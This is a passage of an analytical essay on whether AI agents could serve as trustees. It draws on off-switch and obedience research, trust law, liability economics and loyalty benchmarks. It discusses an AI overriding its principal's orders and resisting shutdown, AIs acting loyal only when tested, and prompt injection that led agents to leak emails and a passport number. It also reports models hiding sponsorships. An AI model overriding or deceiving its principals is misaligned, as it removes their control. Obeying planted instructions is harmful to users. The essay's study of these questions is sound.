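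This limits the damage without anyone judging the AI's individual recommendations, because the hospital only has to compare the AI's report with the known total. But the check protects the hospital less when need is more evenly divided. Suppose 40% of patients need treatment and the AI learns a fact that identifies exactly those patients. A harmful AI could report that none of them need it and that two-thirds of the other 60% do. The total still comes to 40%, so the report passes the check, and the hospital treats that entire 60%, none of whom need it.

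The hospital can tolerate a much higher risk of a bad AI than Dana can. The most the hospital can gain equals the most it can lose, so it should give the AI as much discretion as possible whenever the AI is more likely to help than to harm. Anyone deciding whether to make an AI a trustee would have to estimate both how likely the AI is to be disloyal and how much harm it could do at worst.

Even fairly modest uncertainty about an agent's values can also outweigh the benefit of its better information. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice can choose whether to open a box containing −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. When she decides, she always opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob knows one value that is not in the box. If he shared her preferences, his choices would earn her 2.33 on average. But Bob values opening the box either 4 more or 3 less than she does, and she doesn't know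 which. His choices therefore earn her only about 1.92, so she should keep the decision despite knowing less.

Herrmann and colleagues prove that a principal should hand over every possible decision only if the other party's values are nearly the same as hers and she would accept its judgment on everything. Handing over only particular kinds of decision can make sense even when alignment is considerably worse. They also suggest that a principal could learn by alternating between deciding and delegating and comparing the results, though this becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. Dana would learn little about *b* this way, because she can't tell a bad investment decision from bad luck.

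### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks at a similar choice from the AI's side. A robot can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a human decides whether to allow it. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is. Its bias is zero in the terms of the previous model, so the game deals only with mistakes, not disloyalty.

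In the falling-market example, Dana wants to sell her shares. Suppose that, in thousands of dollars relative to selling, keeping them is worth +10 to her with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. If the AI keeps the shares whatever she says, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. If it defers to her and she always chooses correctly, she keeps the shares when that is worth +10 and sells otherwise, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

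Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. The robot never does better by bypassing a human who always chooses correctly, and it does strictly worse if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Even a fairly confident robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone, since it can learn from the human's choice.

But people make mistakes, especially in falling markets. Let *e* be the chance that Dana chooses wrongly, and suppose it is the same whether she ought to keep or sell. Deferring to her is then worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 10 × *e*, which comes to 8 − 10*e*. Once *e* exceeds 0.2, this is less than the 6 expected from keeping the shares whatever she says, so the AI should keep them over her objection. With equal stakes on both sides, the AI should defer as long as Dana is less likely to be wrong than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues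 give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

This is the best case for giving the AI a trustee's power to refuse, because the AI is loyal and knows how often both it and Dana are wrong. Now suppose the AI is overconfident, but still loyal and right about how often Dana errs. It still believes that keeping the shares is right with probability 0.8, but the true figure is 0.5, and Dana errs with probability 0.3. The AI calculates that deferring is worth 5 and keeping the shares is worth 6, so it overrides her. Keeping the shares is actually worth 0 on average, while deferring is worth 2.

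The AI would make the same mistake even if it heard Dana's order first. After she says "sell", an AI that started at 80% would still think there was a 63% chance that keeping the shares was right, when the correct figure would be 30%. The AI has no bad motive, but it is badly calibrated, meaning that things it considers 80% likely happen much less often than that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective, so designers can't solve the problem by making the AI doubt everything.

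### Obedience and mistaken models

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always obeys with one that tries to learn what a human cares about from her series of orders, then decides whether to follow each one. If she sometimes gives poor orders and the learning robot's model of her is correct, it does better on average than the obedient robot, but it must sometimes disobey to do so. The worse her orders are, the larger its advantage eventually becomes, though it also takes longer to learn from them.

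The results change when the robot's model is wrong. In simulations with ten actions to choose from, a robot whose model left out some of the things the human cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Including irrelevant considerations was much less harmful, because it made the robot more obedient, and the robot still eventually outperformed one that always obeyed. Dana's AI might have an excellent model of returns and taxes that omits the house deposit she has promised her daughter, so her sensible order to sell would look like panic.

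Milli and colleagues also propose a way for the robot to detect this kind of error. The robot obeys its first several orders and tracks which ones it would have rejected. If it would have rejected many, its model is probably missing something and it should stay obedient. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err towards obedience.

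Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the off-switch result fails in the situations where people would most need an off switch. A shutdown button is meant to stop a system when every other safeguard has failed, which may include the system's beliefs about its own goals. In Carey's example, an AI has a 10% chance of a programming error that makes it count a particular loss as a gain. In half of those cases there really is a loss of 50, and the AI goes ahead however firmly the human tells it to stop. Since the human can never gain more than 2, this 5% chance of losing 50 means she would be better off without the AI.

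If the designers instead hard-code the AI to obey a shutdown order, the human can secure an expected gain of 0.9. Even this fails if the AI can avoid situations where the shutdown button works. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) similarly specifies rewards for accepting shutdown rather than relying on the AI's uncertainty about what people want.

### Private information

The original off-switch game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows, which is the opposite of Dana's situation. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes this assumption. It shows that the AI can always defer without loss if the human knows everything the AI knows, and that the AI never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Both results assume that the AI and the human have exactly the same interests. The second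 result therefore seems to support trusteeship for an AI with much better information than its principal only if the AI is already loyal.

Usually each side knows something the other does not. In one example, a person wants an AI's help to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the AI knows which system the deletion code was written for. The wrong code does little harm on the new system but crashes the old one. The best plan is for the AI to run code written for the old system without asking, and to ask before running code written for the new one. This plan has an expected value of 1.75, compared with 1 if the AI always asks. The AI sometimes bypasses her under this plan, even though she is perfectly rational and its only goal is to help her.

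Garber and colleagues found cases where giving the human more information made the AI defer less, because the two could coordinate on a plan in which the AI asked the human less often. Dana would be at least as well off under such a plan, but she couldn't tell from the AI's silence whether it was loyal.

They also assume that asking causes no loss. In the falling market, even if Dana never erred, deferring to her would be worth only 2 more than keeping the shares, so the AI should act alone if waiting for her answer would cause a loss of more than 2. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats deciding when to use limited human attention as a separate problem.

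*Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together guarantee that an AI which learns human values will shut down when it should. Two of them are that the human never asks for an unneeded shutdown and that the AI knows what the human has observed. Dana can't guarantee the first of these, and to meet the second she would have to tell the AI about her daughter's deposit before it decided whether to obey.

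### What an unmonitored principal can know

Being unable to monitor an AI both strengthens and weakens the case for letting it decide. The less Dana knows about investment, the more she could gain from an expert's knowledge. But she also doesn't know how biased or well calibrated the AI is, and whether she would gain depends on both. Her inability to monitor the AI is therefore not enough reason to stop directing it. She could reasonably give up binding instructions if she had good evidence that the AI was loyal and well calibrated, or if fixed limits kept the worst outcome tolerable.

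Tests can provide such evidence without anyone watching every decision. Fudenberg and Liang describe a 2024 proposal by Chen and colleagues to give an AI a mixture of real tasks and tests without revealing which is which. If there are enough tests and the AI remembers its past imperfectly, a disloyal AI eventually reveals its disloyalty or behaves well to avoid detection. Testers could similarly measure calibration by counting how often an AI is right when it reports 80% confidence.

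For Dana's AI, the testers could invent clients and markets. But they would need cases with a known right answer, which are hard to construct for decisions that no human investor can judge. They would also have to be independent of the provider, since its commission may cause the bias.

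## How trust law replaces supervision, and whether its duties can bind an AI

The case for letting an AI refuse Dana's orders depended on knowing how loyal the AI was. Trust law assumes that any trustee may be tempted. It leaves the trustee free to decide and tries to make disloyalty unprofitable. Judges developed these rules for human trustees, who have money and reputations to lose. An AI may have neither, although the company that runs it has both.

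### How trust law restrains a trustee nobody directs

Suppose Dana's $400,000 is in trust for her and her daughter, and the AI manages it as trustee. Neither of them can tell it what to buy, but it must keep the trust's property apart from everyone else's. *An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law* (Sitkoff, 2014) lists duties to collect and protect the property, label it as the trust's, avoid mixing it with other money and keep adequate records. If Dana's shares are in a separate account, anyone who can read a bank statement can see from the balance that $20,000 is missing.

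The AI must also invest prudently. Brown's *AI and trusteeship* takes the English standard from *Speight v Gaunt* (1883), which requires the precautions that an ordinary prudent man of business would take in managing similar affairs of his own. Professionals must meet a higher standard. The test is about the trustee's judgment, so a loss does not by itself prove a breach. Dana couldn't apply this test to her AI, but a court could hear expert witnesses, at least while some expert understands investment as well as the AI does.

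The duty of prudence gives beneficiaries fairly weak protection even against human trustees. In *Nestlé v National Westminster Bank* (1993), a bank misunderstood its powers under a family trust and failed to review the investments. A beneficiary sued and lost because she could not prove that the bank's mistakes had left her worse off.

The rules on loyalty avoid this difficulty because they apply whether or not the trustee's decision was a good one. A trustee may not act where its own interests conflict with the beneficiaries', and it may not profit from its position without authority. If the AI buys a fund that pays the AI's provider an unauthorised commission, the provider can't defend the commission by showing that the fund did well.

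After a breach, the beneficiary can claim either compensation for her loss or the trustee's gain. *Fiduciary duties*, a dictionary entry by Frankel, explains that she can claim the gain even if she lost nothing. Suppose the AI finds a private share offering while investing for Dana, and its provider buys the shares for itself and makes $100,000. If Dana's trust could never have bought the shares, her compensation would be zero, but she could still claim the $100,000.

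Finally, the trustee must keep accounts and show them to the beneficiaries when they ask. According to Brown, the trust document cannot exclude this duty. But the trustee usually does not have to give reasons for its discretionary decisions, as English courts confirmed in *Re Londonderry's Settlement* (1964). Trust law therefore relies more on records of what a trustee did than on the trustee's explanations. That suits an AI whose stated reasons may have little to do with how it reached a decision, provided the AI does not also write the records.

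### A market lease and a child

The strict rule on profits goes back to *Keech v Sandford* (1726). A man left his lease of a market's profits to a trustee for a child's benefit. Before the lease ran out, the trustee asked the landlord to renew it for the child. According to the old law report reproduced in judy.legal's *Keech v. Sanford*, the landlord refused because a lease of profits gave him no goods to seize if the rent went unpaid. He would have had to rely on a promise to pay, which a child could not make. The trustee then took the new lease for himself.

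Lord Chancellor King ordered the trustee to transfer the lease to the child and hand over the profits he had made since the renewal. CaseMine's *Keech v. Sandford* records that the order also protected the trustee against his obligations under the lease. King found no fraud and accepted that it might seem hard for the trustee to be "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease", but he thought the trustee should have let it run out.

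It is hard to say what the child had lost, because the landlord had refused to deal with him and an honest trustee who followed King's advice would have left him with nothing. King was concerned about future trustees. In the passage that judy.legal reproduces, he reasoned that if trustees could keep leases that landlords had refused to renew for beneficiaries, few beneficiaries would get renewals.

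A trustee who wanted the lease could have asked for the child's renewal half-heartedly, or hinted that he would welcome a refusal. The child could not have monitored that conversation, and a judge might not have been able to reconstruct it later. If the trustee can't keep the lease either way, he has no reason to spoil the negotiation, and the court doesn't need to know whether he did. The rule therefore applies without proof of loss or bad faith, which makes it useful to a beneficiary like Dana. She would only have to show that the opportunity to buy the private shares came from managing her trust and that the provider took it, not that her AI had steered the offering away from her trust.

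The rule is still strict. In *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025), the UK Supreme Court upheld it against three people who had agreed to pursue a business opportunity for their principal and then pursued it for themselves. They were liable even if the principal would have let them keep some of the profit had they asked. Lord Briggs, as quoted by LawTeacher, described the duty to account for profits as a duty in its own right, which does not depend on the breach of another.

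Blackstone Chambers's summary of the case (2025) puts the profits at about $170 million. The courts let the three keep 25% as an allowance for their work, and they had to give up the rest, roughly $128 million. Such an allowance softens the rule for fiduciaries whose own effort created much of the value, but it leaves them with something to gain from a breach.

### The minimum that nobody can waive

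Most of these duties are defaults. A settlor can authorise a conflict in the trust document, or a beneficiary can consent to one. Sitkoff explains that consent counts only if the fiduciary has disclosed the material facts, and that the fiduciary must still act in good faith and deal fairly. These rules work well for a client who can judge what she is agreeing to. Dana would probably click "accept" on a notice that her AI sometimes recommends its provider's funds, but the notice gives her little protection if she can't tell whether a particular fund suits her.

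Trustees have some duties that the trust document cannot remove. In the English case *Armitage v Nurse* (1997), Lord Justice Millett held that trustees owe beneficiaries an "irreducible core of obligations", and that without enforceable rights there would be no trust. This core requires only that trustees act honestly and in good faith for the beneficiaries' benefit, and the court allowed a clause that excused the trustees from liability even for gross negligence. American law requires a little more. Sitkoff cites the American Law Institute's *Restatement* of trusts, under which no clause can excuse bad faith or indifference to the beneficiaries' interests.

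Sitkoff also discusses *McNeil v McNeil* (2002), in which a trust document declared that no court could review the trustees' decisions. Delaware's Supreme Court reviewed them anyway, reasoning that a trust without any binding obligation is a trust in name only and is closer to an outright gift. By the same reasoning, an AI could be called a trustee in name only if its provider advertised it as a trustee but disclaimed all responsibility in its terms of service.

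The core is also awkward to apply to an AI because honesty and good faith are states of mind. A court can infer them from a human trustee's letters and conduct, but it is unclear what would count as good faith or indifference in software. A settlor can weaken the duties that courts can apply without examining anyone's state of mind, such as prudence and the ban on profits. If a provider excluded every duty it legally could, Dana would be left with the duty of honesty and good faith, which is the hardest to apply to a machine.

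### Liability instead of supervision

Sitkoff's account builds on Easterbrook and Fischel's 1993 article and on one by Robert Cooter and Bradley Freedman (1991). Its core is Easterbrook and Fischel's idea that deterrence afterwards can replace supervision beforehand. The fiduciary acts freely at the time, and the principal can later examine the decision and bring a claim if it was disloyal or careless.

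Sitkoff finds each alternative incomplete. Nobody can write instructions for every future event, and strict instructions waste the expertise that the principal is paying for. Results are an imperfect measure of an agent's effort because they depend partly on luck. Performance pay helps to a limited extent. An estate agent on a 5% commission would not spend $100 worth of effort to raise the price of a house by $1,000, because the agent would get only $50 of the increase.

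Courts sometimes impose fiduciary duties because a client can't monitor an expert. In *Burdett v Miller* (1992), a federal appeals court in Chicago held that an investment adviser owed these duties, which advisers did not owe automatically. He had claimed to be both expert and trustworthy, and his client had no way of checking how he used his expertise.

The liability needed to deter a disloyal deal depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose Dana's provider can gain $100,000 from such a deal, and there is a 10% chance that someone will discover it and prove a breach. If the provider only has to return the money when caught, it keeps $90,000 on average. To remove the expected profit, the total it pays when caught, including the returned gain, must be at least $100,000 ÷ 0.1, or $1,000,000.

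| Chance of getting caught | Payment needed to cancel a $100,000 gain |
|---|---|
| 100% | $100,000 |
| 50% | $200,000 |
| 10% | $1,000,000 |
| 1% | $10,000,000 |
| 0.1% | $100,000,000 |

Making a trustee surrender the gain is enough to deter a breach only when detection is certain. Punitive damages can help when detection is uncertain, and Sitkoff reports that modern American law allows them for serious breaches such as taking secret profits. A human trustee may also lose fees, future clients or a professional licence.

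The other way to fill the gap is to make breaches easier to prove. If the law allowed a trustee to deal with its own provider on fair terms, Dana would have to show that a deal was unfair, which might require an investment expert at least as good as the AI. If the law bans all such deals, she only has to show that the provider was on the other side. If this raises the chance of proving a breach from 10% to 50%, the payment needed falls from $1,000,000 to $200,000. These percentages are invented, but the effect is general, because a flat ban replaces a question of judgment with a question of fact that can be settled with a log or a bank statement.

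A ban also rules out some good deals. The provider's own fund might be the cheapest on the market, and Dana's trust could not buy it. The ban is usually worth this loss when the beneficiary can't tell good deals from bad ones, but the loss grows if one company comes to sell most of the things an AI might buy.

Bans do little to prevent disloyalty that leaves no trace. Suppose the provider trains its AI to describe certain investments slightly too favourably, and the chance of anyone proving this is 0.1%. If the provider stands to gain $100,000, the penalty would have to be $100 million to deter it. A company with only $50 million can't pay that, so deterrence fails whenever the chance of getting caught is below 0.2%. Very large penalties also frighten off honest providers. If courts wrongly made an honest company pay $10 million 1% of the time, its average cost would be $100,000, as much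 as the dishonest company hoped to gain.

A bias in an AI's decisions can be more profitable when it affects many accounts, but also easier to detect. An AI that takes $100 from each of a million clients gains $100 million, and hardly any client would sue over $100. But if an auditor has a 0.1% chance of noticing the bias in any one account, the chance of noticing it at least once in 1,000 accounts is about 63%, provided that the chances are independent. They may not be, since whatever hides the bias in one account may hide it in all of them. Even so, an auditor can compare thousands of accounts run by the same software, which is rarely possible with a human trustee.

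### The AI as trustee

All of this assumes that whoever makes the decisions has something to lose. Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that the analogy with human fiduciaries fails on this point. An AI has no assets, income, reputation or freedom at stake, so the threat of liability gives it no reason to be loyal.

Kolt reaches a similar conclusion by examining the sanctions available against agents. Fines and disgrace do not matter to a system that does not value money or reputation. The principal can end the relationship, but this may be expensive if a business has come to depend on the AI, or difficult if the AI resists shutdown. Kolt adds that penalties often address the wrong problem, since many AI failures come from incompetence rather than disloyalty.

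Legislators could respond by letting an AI own property. Suppose Dana's AI had a $1 million reserve for paying damages. The reserve would help compensate Dana, but it would not deter the AI unless the AI cared about keeping it. Its designers could try to make it care, but if they succeeded, it would have a reason to hide its mistakes from her. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who observes that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. An AI designed to value its freedom would likewise have a reason to resist shutdown.

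Human trustees also have conflicts of interest, and trust law has managed them for centuries, so this objection is not decisive. But people are already self-interested, whereas designers would be adding self-interest to an AI so that penalties could control it. They would be taking a serious risk for a deterrent that works poorly when breaches are hard to detect.

Li, in *Artificial Fiduciaries*, is more optimistic. Li proposes that companies appoint AI systems as independent directors alongside human ones, with duties of care and loyalty adapted to algorithms. Human directors often have friendships or business ties with the managers they are supposed to oversee, and Li thinks an AI could be truly independent. Li also borrows law professor Eugene Volokh's argument that society needs compassionate judgment, not necessarily compassionate judges. On this view, an AI should be judged by whether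 it achieves the aims of fiduciary law, not by its inner life.

This is a good answer to the objection that an AI lacks a conscience. It does less to answer the objection about deterrence, because an AI that can do the job may still have no reason to do it faithfully. Its independence also depends on who controls it, since an AI director with no friends on the board may still favour the company that trained it. Li recognises other dangers, including bias, opaque reasoning and "super directors" who dominate the discussion, and recommends transparency and cooperation with human directors.

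Rhee (2026) sets stricter conditions in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, arguing that nothing should run a business unless the law can impose duties and accountability on it. An AI manager would therefore need legal personhood, and the owners would need to contract for fiduciary duties, approve certain decisions, monitor it well and keep the power to remove it. These safeguards are sensible for a company with capable owners, but a trust was considered because Dana couldn't monitor the AI. Monitoring and removal are the protections that an agent's principal has, so an AI that met all of Rhee's conditions would have little need to be a trustee.

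Existing law does not recognize an AI as a trustee. In *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), Winston Ma discusses OpenClaw, software that lets AI agents act continuously through a user's accounts. He argues that such agents increasingly resemble trustees because they have standing authority and use their own discretion. However, they cannot own the assets or be sued, and their "fiduciary duty" is ultimately a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or operator gives the model.

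Brown would keep a human trustee and let the AI help with record-keeping, calculations and market analysis. Brown argues partly that trusteeship takes human judgment. In *Lloyds Bank v Duker* (1987), one beneficiary was due a little over half the shares in a company that owned a hotel. The court made the trustees sell the shares and divide the money instead of handing him his portion, because a controlling stake was worth more per share than the minority stakes left for the others. Brown thinks such decisions are beyond current AI, but this is doubtful because a capable model can easily follow the court's reasoning. Brown's point about legal personality is stronger.

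A human trustee can be sued, but a trustee who relies on an AI that invests better than any human has the same trouble checking its work that Dana had. Brown tells trustees to cross-check the AI's suggestions and avoid relying on it too heavily, which gets harder as the AI improves. The trustee may end up insuring Dana against mistakes that neither of them can detect.

### The company as trustee

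The duty could instead fall on the company behind the AI, which has money, wants customers and can be held liable. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* argues that companies could owe the duty even if software can't. Marks makes this case in more detail in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* and places the duty on the deployer, the company that offers the AI to users.

Marks would have courts decide which chatbots count as fiduciaries by looking at how the company marketed and designed the system, how the system presented itself and how users actually relied on it. If Dana's AI told her that it was her financial adviser and would look after her interests, those words could help to create a duty of loyalty for its deployer, even if no employee had written them. That duty would forbid kickbacks and self-dealing, and the deployer could not escape it through standard terms of service.

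This would give Dana more than the core in *Armitage v Nurse*. Courts could also avoid much of the difficulty about good faith by using objective standards, an approach Marks credits to Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who describe AI systems as "risky agents without intentions". Under an objective standard, a court would judge whether the AI behaved as a reasonable fiduciary would have, regardless of what it meant to do. Trust law already contains such standards. The decision in *Keech v Sandford* depended on who ended up with the lease, and prudence is judged by what a careful investor would have done. A court could compare the AI's trades with those of a prudent trustee without deciding whether the AI had a mind.

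Deterrence works best when the company has chosen to be disloyal. If executives tell their engineers to favour funds that pay commission, they know what they stand to gain, and contracts, emails and payments will probably prove what they did. Instructions in a system prompt also leave a written record. The company can also stop the practice when the expected penalty exceeds the commission.

It is harder to deter a company from releasing an AI whose disloyalty it does not know about. In that case, the company gains by avoiding the expense of testing. Suppose testing would cost $2 million and would prevent $30 million of losses to clients. If clients can trace only 5% of those losses to the company, its expected liability is $1.5 million, so it saves money by not testing. If they can trace 10%, its expected liability rises to $3 million, so testing saves it money. The law can therefore make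 a company more careful without deterring the AI itself, but only if courts can connect enough of the harm to the company.

Cheong and colleagues doubt that courts can work out who is at fault when an AI causes harm. One company may train the model, another run it and a third build the product, while others supply data and tools, and each can blame the rest. Without internal logs and developers' instructions, a court may be unable to tell whether a bad recommendation came from careless testing, a risk that the company knowingly took or a restriction that it added to prevent a worse harm. Cheong and colleagues also think that the rule making employers liable for their employees fits AI badly. It covers only what employees do within the scope of their employment, which courts decide by looking for personal motives and human failings that an AI does not have.

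But these are reasons to change how liability works. Cheong and colleagues suggest that the law could impose strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for certain kinds of harm, make companies disprove fault when they control the evidence, or presume that a defect caused the harm. They cite the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which combines strict liability with presumptions of this kind. In Dana's case, one company could agree in advance to answer for everything the AI does and recover money from its suppliers later. She would then have a single trustee to sue.

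If the company is the trustee, Dana can sue it, but she also gives legal power over her savings to the party with the clearest conflict of interest. The AI has no financial motive to earn commissions, but its provider may. Trust law has long dealt with this arrangement, because banks that sell investments also act as trustees. The conflict is another reason to ban all purchases of the provider's products rather than allow them on fair terms.

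### Training loyalty instead of enforcing it

An engineer might reply that people need the threat of liability because they sometimes prefer their own interests to their clients'. If developers could train an AI to care only about Dana and her daughter, there would be nothing to deter. Such an AI could also be more reliable than a human trustee who fears liability, since it would behave well even when it had no chance of getting caught. This reliability matters most at the bottom of the table above, where no practical penalty works.

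Nothing in trust law rules this out. Settlors have always tried to choose honest trustees as well as to threaten dishonest ones. But the provider usually does the training. Cheong and colleagues emphasise that a provider shapes an AI's reasoning from the inside, through training data, fine-tuning and filters, whereas an outsider who wants to corrupt a human adviser has to bribe or persuade them. A company that profits from commission could train its AI to be loyal to Dana in everything except the choice of funds. Holding the company liable therefore supports loyalty in the AI, because the threat of a lawsuit gives the company a reason to train the AI properly.

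Somebody also has to verify that the training worked. A loyal AI and one that behaves loyally only while it thinks it is being tested would produce similar records. Hidden tests can reduce this uncertainty, but they work by detecting disloyalty, which deterrence also requires. Training removes the need to detect breaches only if people already have good evidence that it succeeded.

Cheong and colleagues also warn that an AI with undivided loyalty to its user might ignore its provider's safety restrictions and help with crimes. A human trustee has to obey the law, so an AI's trained loyalty would need similar limits. The provider would have to write those limits, and Dana couldn't easily tell whether they protected the public or the provider's profits.

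The AI also has to identify whom it should be loyal to. Current systems read a user's request, a web page and a stranger's email as one stream of text. A stranger can therefore plant instructions in material the AI reads, a technique called prompt injection. Cheong and colleagues report a 2026 study by Shapira and colleagues in which agents gave away 124 emails containing sensitive personal information after someone other than their owner made a request sound urgent. In another case, an agent recognised that it ought to consult its owner before obeying a stranger, but obeyed without asking. These agents had no financial motive for disloyalty. They were disloyal in effect because they were easy to fool, and neither liability nor good intentions would be enough to fix that.

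### Tests of loyalty in current models

Few researchers have tested fiduciary duties directly. In the most detailed study, *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) had AI agents negotiate for simulated clients over refunds, medical bills, rents and second-hand sales. Liu told each agent the worst terms its client would accept, which deals needed the client's approval and some private facts about the client, such as a diagnosis or a deadline. The agent had up to ten turns to bargain with a scripted opponent and could ask the client for permission at any point.

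Liu built 1,764 scenarios by combining 252 situations with each of seven bargaining tactics, including false urgency, requests for unnecessary information and prompt injection. Liu used 1,435 of them to test 17 models. An agent succeeded only if it reached the right outcome without breaching its duties of loyalty, obedience or confidentiality. The right outcome was sometimes to walk away without a deal.

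The models succeeded in between 6% and 75% of scenarios. A simple program with fixed rules succeeded in 92%, so the task was possible, although Liu wrote those rules knowing how the scenarios were generated. The models made 13,755 agreements, and 48% involved at least one breach. The best model breached a duty in 18% of its agreements and the worst in 96%.

This does not mean that the agents accepted deals beyond their clients' limits half the time. In 16 of the 17 models, the agent more often revealed the limit to the other side. In one negotiation over an internet bill, the company had offered a $140 credit. The agent asked for $165 but added that the client would need at least $145, and the company settled at $145. The agent had followed its instructions about price but given up most of what it could have won.

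Liu used the rule-based program to measure how much such a leak hurts the client. On a scale where 0 is the client's limit and 1 is the best deal a faithful agent could get, the program averaged 0.70. When Liu added one sentence revealing the limit, the average fell to zero. This is close to a worst case, because the scripted opponent exploited every leak it recognised, making it harsher than most AI opponents today. Still, 29% of the agreements that involved a breach left the client better off than their limit, so a client looking only at the result would have had no reason to complain.

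Prompt injection did the most damage, raising the share of negotiations with a breach by 16 percentage points compared with a cooperative opponent. False urgency had no clear effect. One agent gave out its client's passport number and home address because the other side claimed in a message that an automated compliance check required them.

Liu tried three remedies on one model. One, adding a checklist of fiduciary duties to its instructions, made no significant difference. Another, a more elaborate set of instructions from an earlier benchmark called PrincipalBench, reduced breaches but made the agent so cautious that its agreement rate fell from 59% to 26% and its overall success rate fell by seven points. Liu reports that PrincipalBench found a similar trade-off with distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. The distillation result is some evidence that training cannot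 easily produce loyalty, but it is indirect, because it covers only one training method and doesn't show what a large company could do with more effort.

The third remedy was ordinary code that blocked binding actions the client had not authorised. It prevented nearly all unauthorised agreements. It did not stop leaks, because it did not check the agent's messages.

All 17 models had publicly available weights and at most 120 billion parameters, and Liu ran them with extended reasoning turned off or set low. Liu did not test the strongest commercial models, so the 48% figure may overstate how often they would fail. Larger models also tended to do better than smaller ones in the same model family, although the trends were not statistically significant. The benchmark provides stronger evidence that the number of deals an agent closes is a poor measure of its loyalty.

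A conflict between the user and the provider tests more directly the duty that *Keech v Sandford* enforced. Cheong and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Wu and colleagues of how 23 language models recommended products, some of them sponsored. Most models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. Some promoted predatory services such as payday loans when the system prompt told them to. They did this by leaving things out and presenting the choices in a biased way, without openly lying.

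These results are stronger evidence of whom the models obey than of any greed of their own. A model that follows its deployer's instructions will be disloyal to the user whenever the deployer tells it to be, which supports Marks's proposal to hold the deployer responsible.

### Duties that can be built into the system

Liu's blocking code suggests another way to bind an AI, one that doesn't depend on fear or loyalty. A human trustee usually has the power to steal and refrains because of conscience or the risk of getting caught. Designers can withhold from an AI some of the powers that a trustee could abuse. An independent bank could hold Dana's shares and let the AI trade them but never withdraw the proceeds. Software could reject any purchase from the provider or its partners. The bank could also keep the transaction records, so that Dana wouldn't have to rely on the AI's account of what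 it had done.

These measures reproduce separate accounts, part of the ban on conflicts of interest, and much of the duty to account. They prevent breaches instead of punishing them, so their effect does not depend on the chance of detection. But they have to be secure against an AI that is good at finding ways around restrictions. Someone also has to keep the list of the provider's partners up to date, and if the provider does this itself, it can leave off the partner that pays it most.

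Prudence and confidentiality are hard to enforce through code because they depend on judgment. Code can stop the AI from putting more than 10% of the trust into one company, but it can't determine whether a permitted investment suits a 62-year-old with a daughter to provide for. It also can't easily detect every sentence that gives away a secret, or the AI's failure to mention a better fund. For these duties, Dana would still depend on good training and on the company's fear of liability.

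That fear also depends on someone bringing a claim. The wrong done to the child in *Keech v Sandford* was visible, because the trustee was openly collecting the market's profits, but Dana may never learn that she has anything to sue over.

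## Who enforces a trust when the beneficiary cannot

If a beneficiary can't sue her trustee, someone else can sue on her behalf, as an adult had to for the child in *Keech v Sandford*. Trust law has never expected every beneficiary to monitor her own trustee. When she can't, the law relies on a judge, a relative, an official or a professional, and the trust protects her only as well as that person does the job.

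When a beneficiary cannot enforce a trust, judges, relatives or officials have to do it. This is a problem for anyone who thinks an AI should be a trustee because humans cannot monitor it, since those enforcers are human and could not monitor it either.

### The beneficiary principle

In 1801 Ann Cracherode made a will leaving the remainder of her personal property to the Bishop of Durham, to spend on whatever "objects of benevolence and liberality" he most approved of. Her relatives challenged the gift in the High Court of Chancery in *Morice v The Bishop of Durham* (1804). Their lawyers argued that "liberality" could cover almost anything, even a public exhibition of pictures, so no court could say what the trust was for or make anyone carry it out. The relatives won, even though the bishop did not claim the money for himself.

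The judge Sir William Grant held that a non-charitable trust must have a definite object. ITPA's *The Beneficiary Principle under English law*, a guide for practitioners, quotes his reason: "There must be somebody in whose favour the court can decree performance". Lord Eldon upheld the decision in 1805, reasoning that a court can't correct bad administration or order good administration if it can't tell what the trust is for.

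Lawyers now call this the beneficiary principle, and it applies even when the trustee is honest. A court could not have supervised the bishop, honest or corrupt, because it would have had no standard to judge him by and no claimant to act for.

Crawford argues that the principle exists to give every trustee a monitor. If so, the law can make exceptions when there is another way to monitor the trustee. Modern law permits trusts for animals and frozen human remains, and Crawford thinks it most likely permits them for the perpetual upkeep of an AI companion. None of these can sue. Crawford worries that such trusts take power from people with rights and give it to trustees, so he would impose heavier duties, more oversight, time limits and caps on the money involved.

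On this reading, a trust can work for Dana even if she can't monitor the AI, as long as somebody else can. The choice of that person matters a good deal because, as Hudson and Mitchell (2026) point out in *Standing in trusts law*, whoever has the right to bring a case decides how the law is enforced.

### Who can act for the beneficiary

A court can order a trustee to produce accounts, repay money or step down, but it usually waits for someone to ask. If Dana's daughter were still a child, an adult would have to ask on her behalf. A parent can often do this if the parent's interests don't conflict with the child's, and otherwise the court can appoint a representative.

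The settlor can also arrange for supervision when she sets up the trust. She can appoint two trustees, and the *Uniform Trust Code* requires each to take reasonable care to stop the other from committing a serious breach. She can name a protector, an outsider who may have the power to veto certain decisions or replace the trustee. If the trust is for a dog, she can name a person in the trust document to sue on the dog's behalf, or a court can appoint one.

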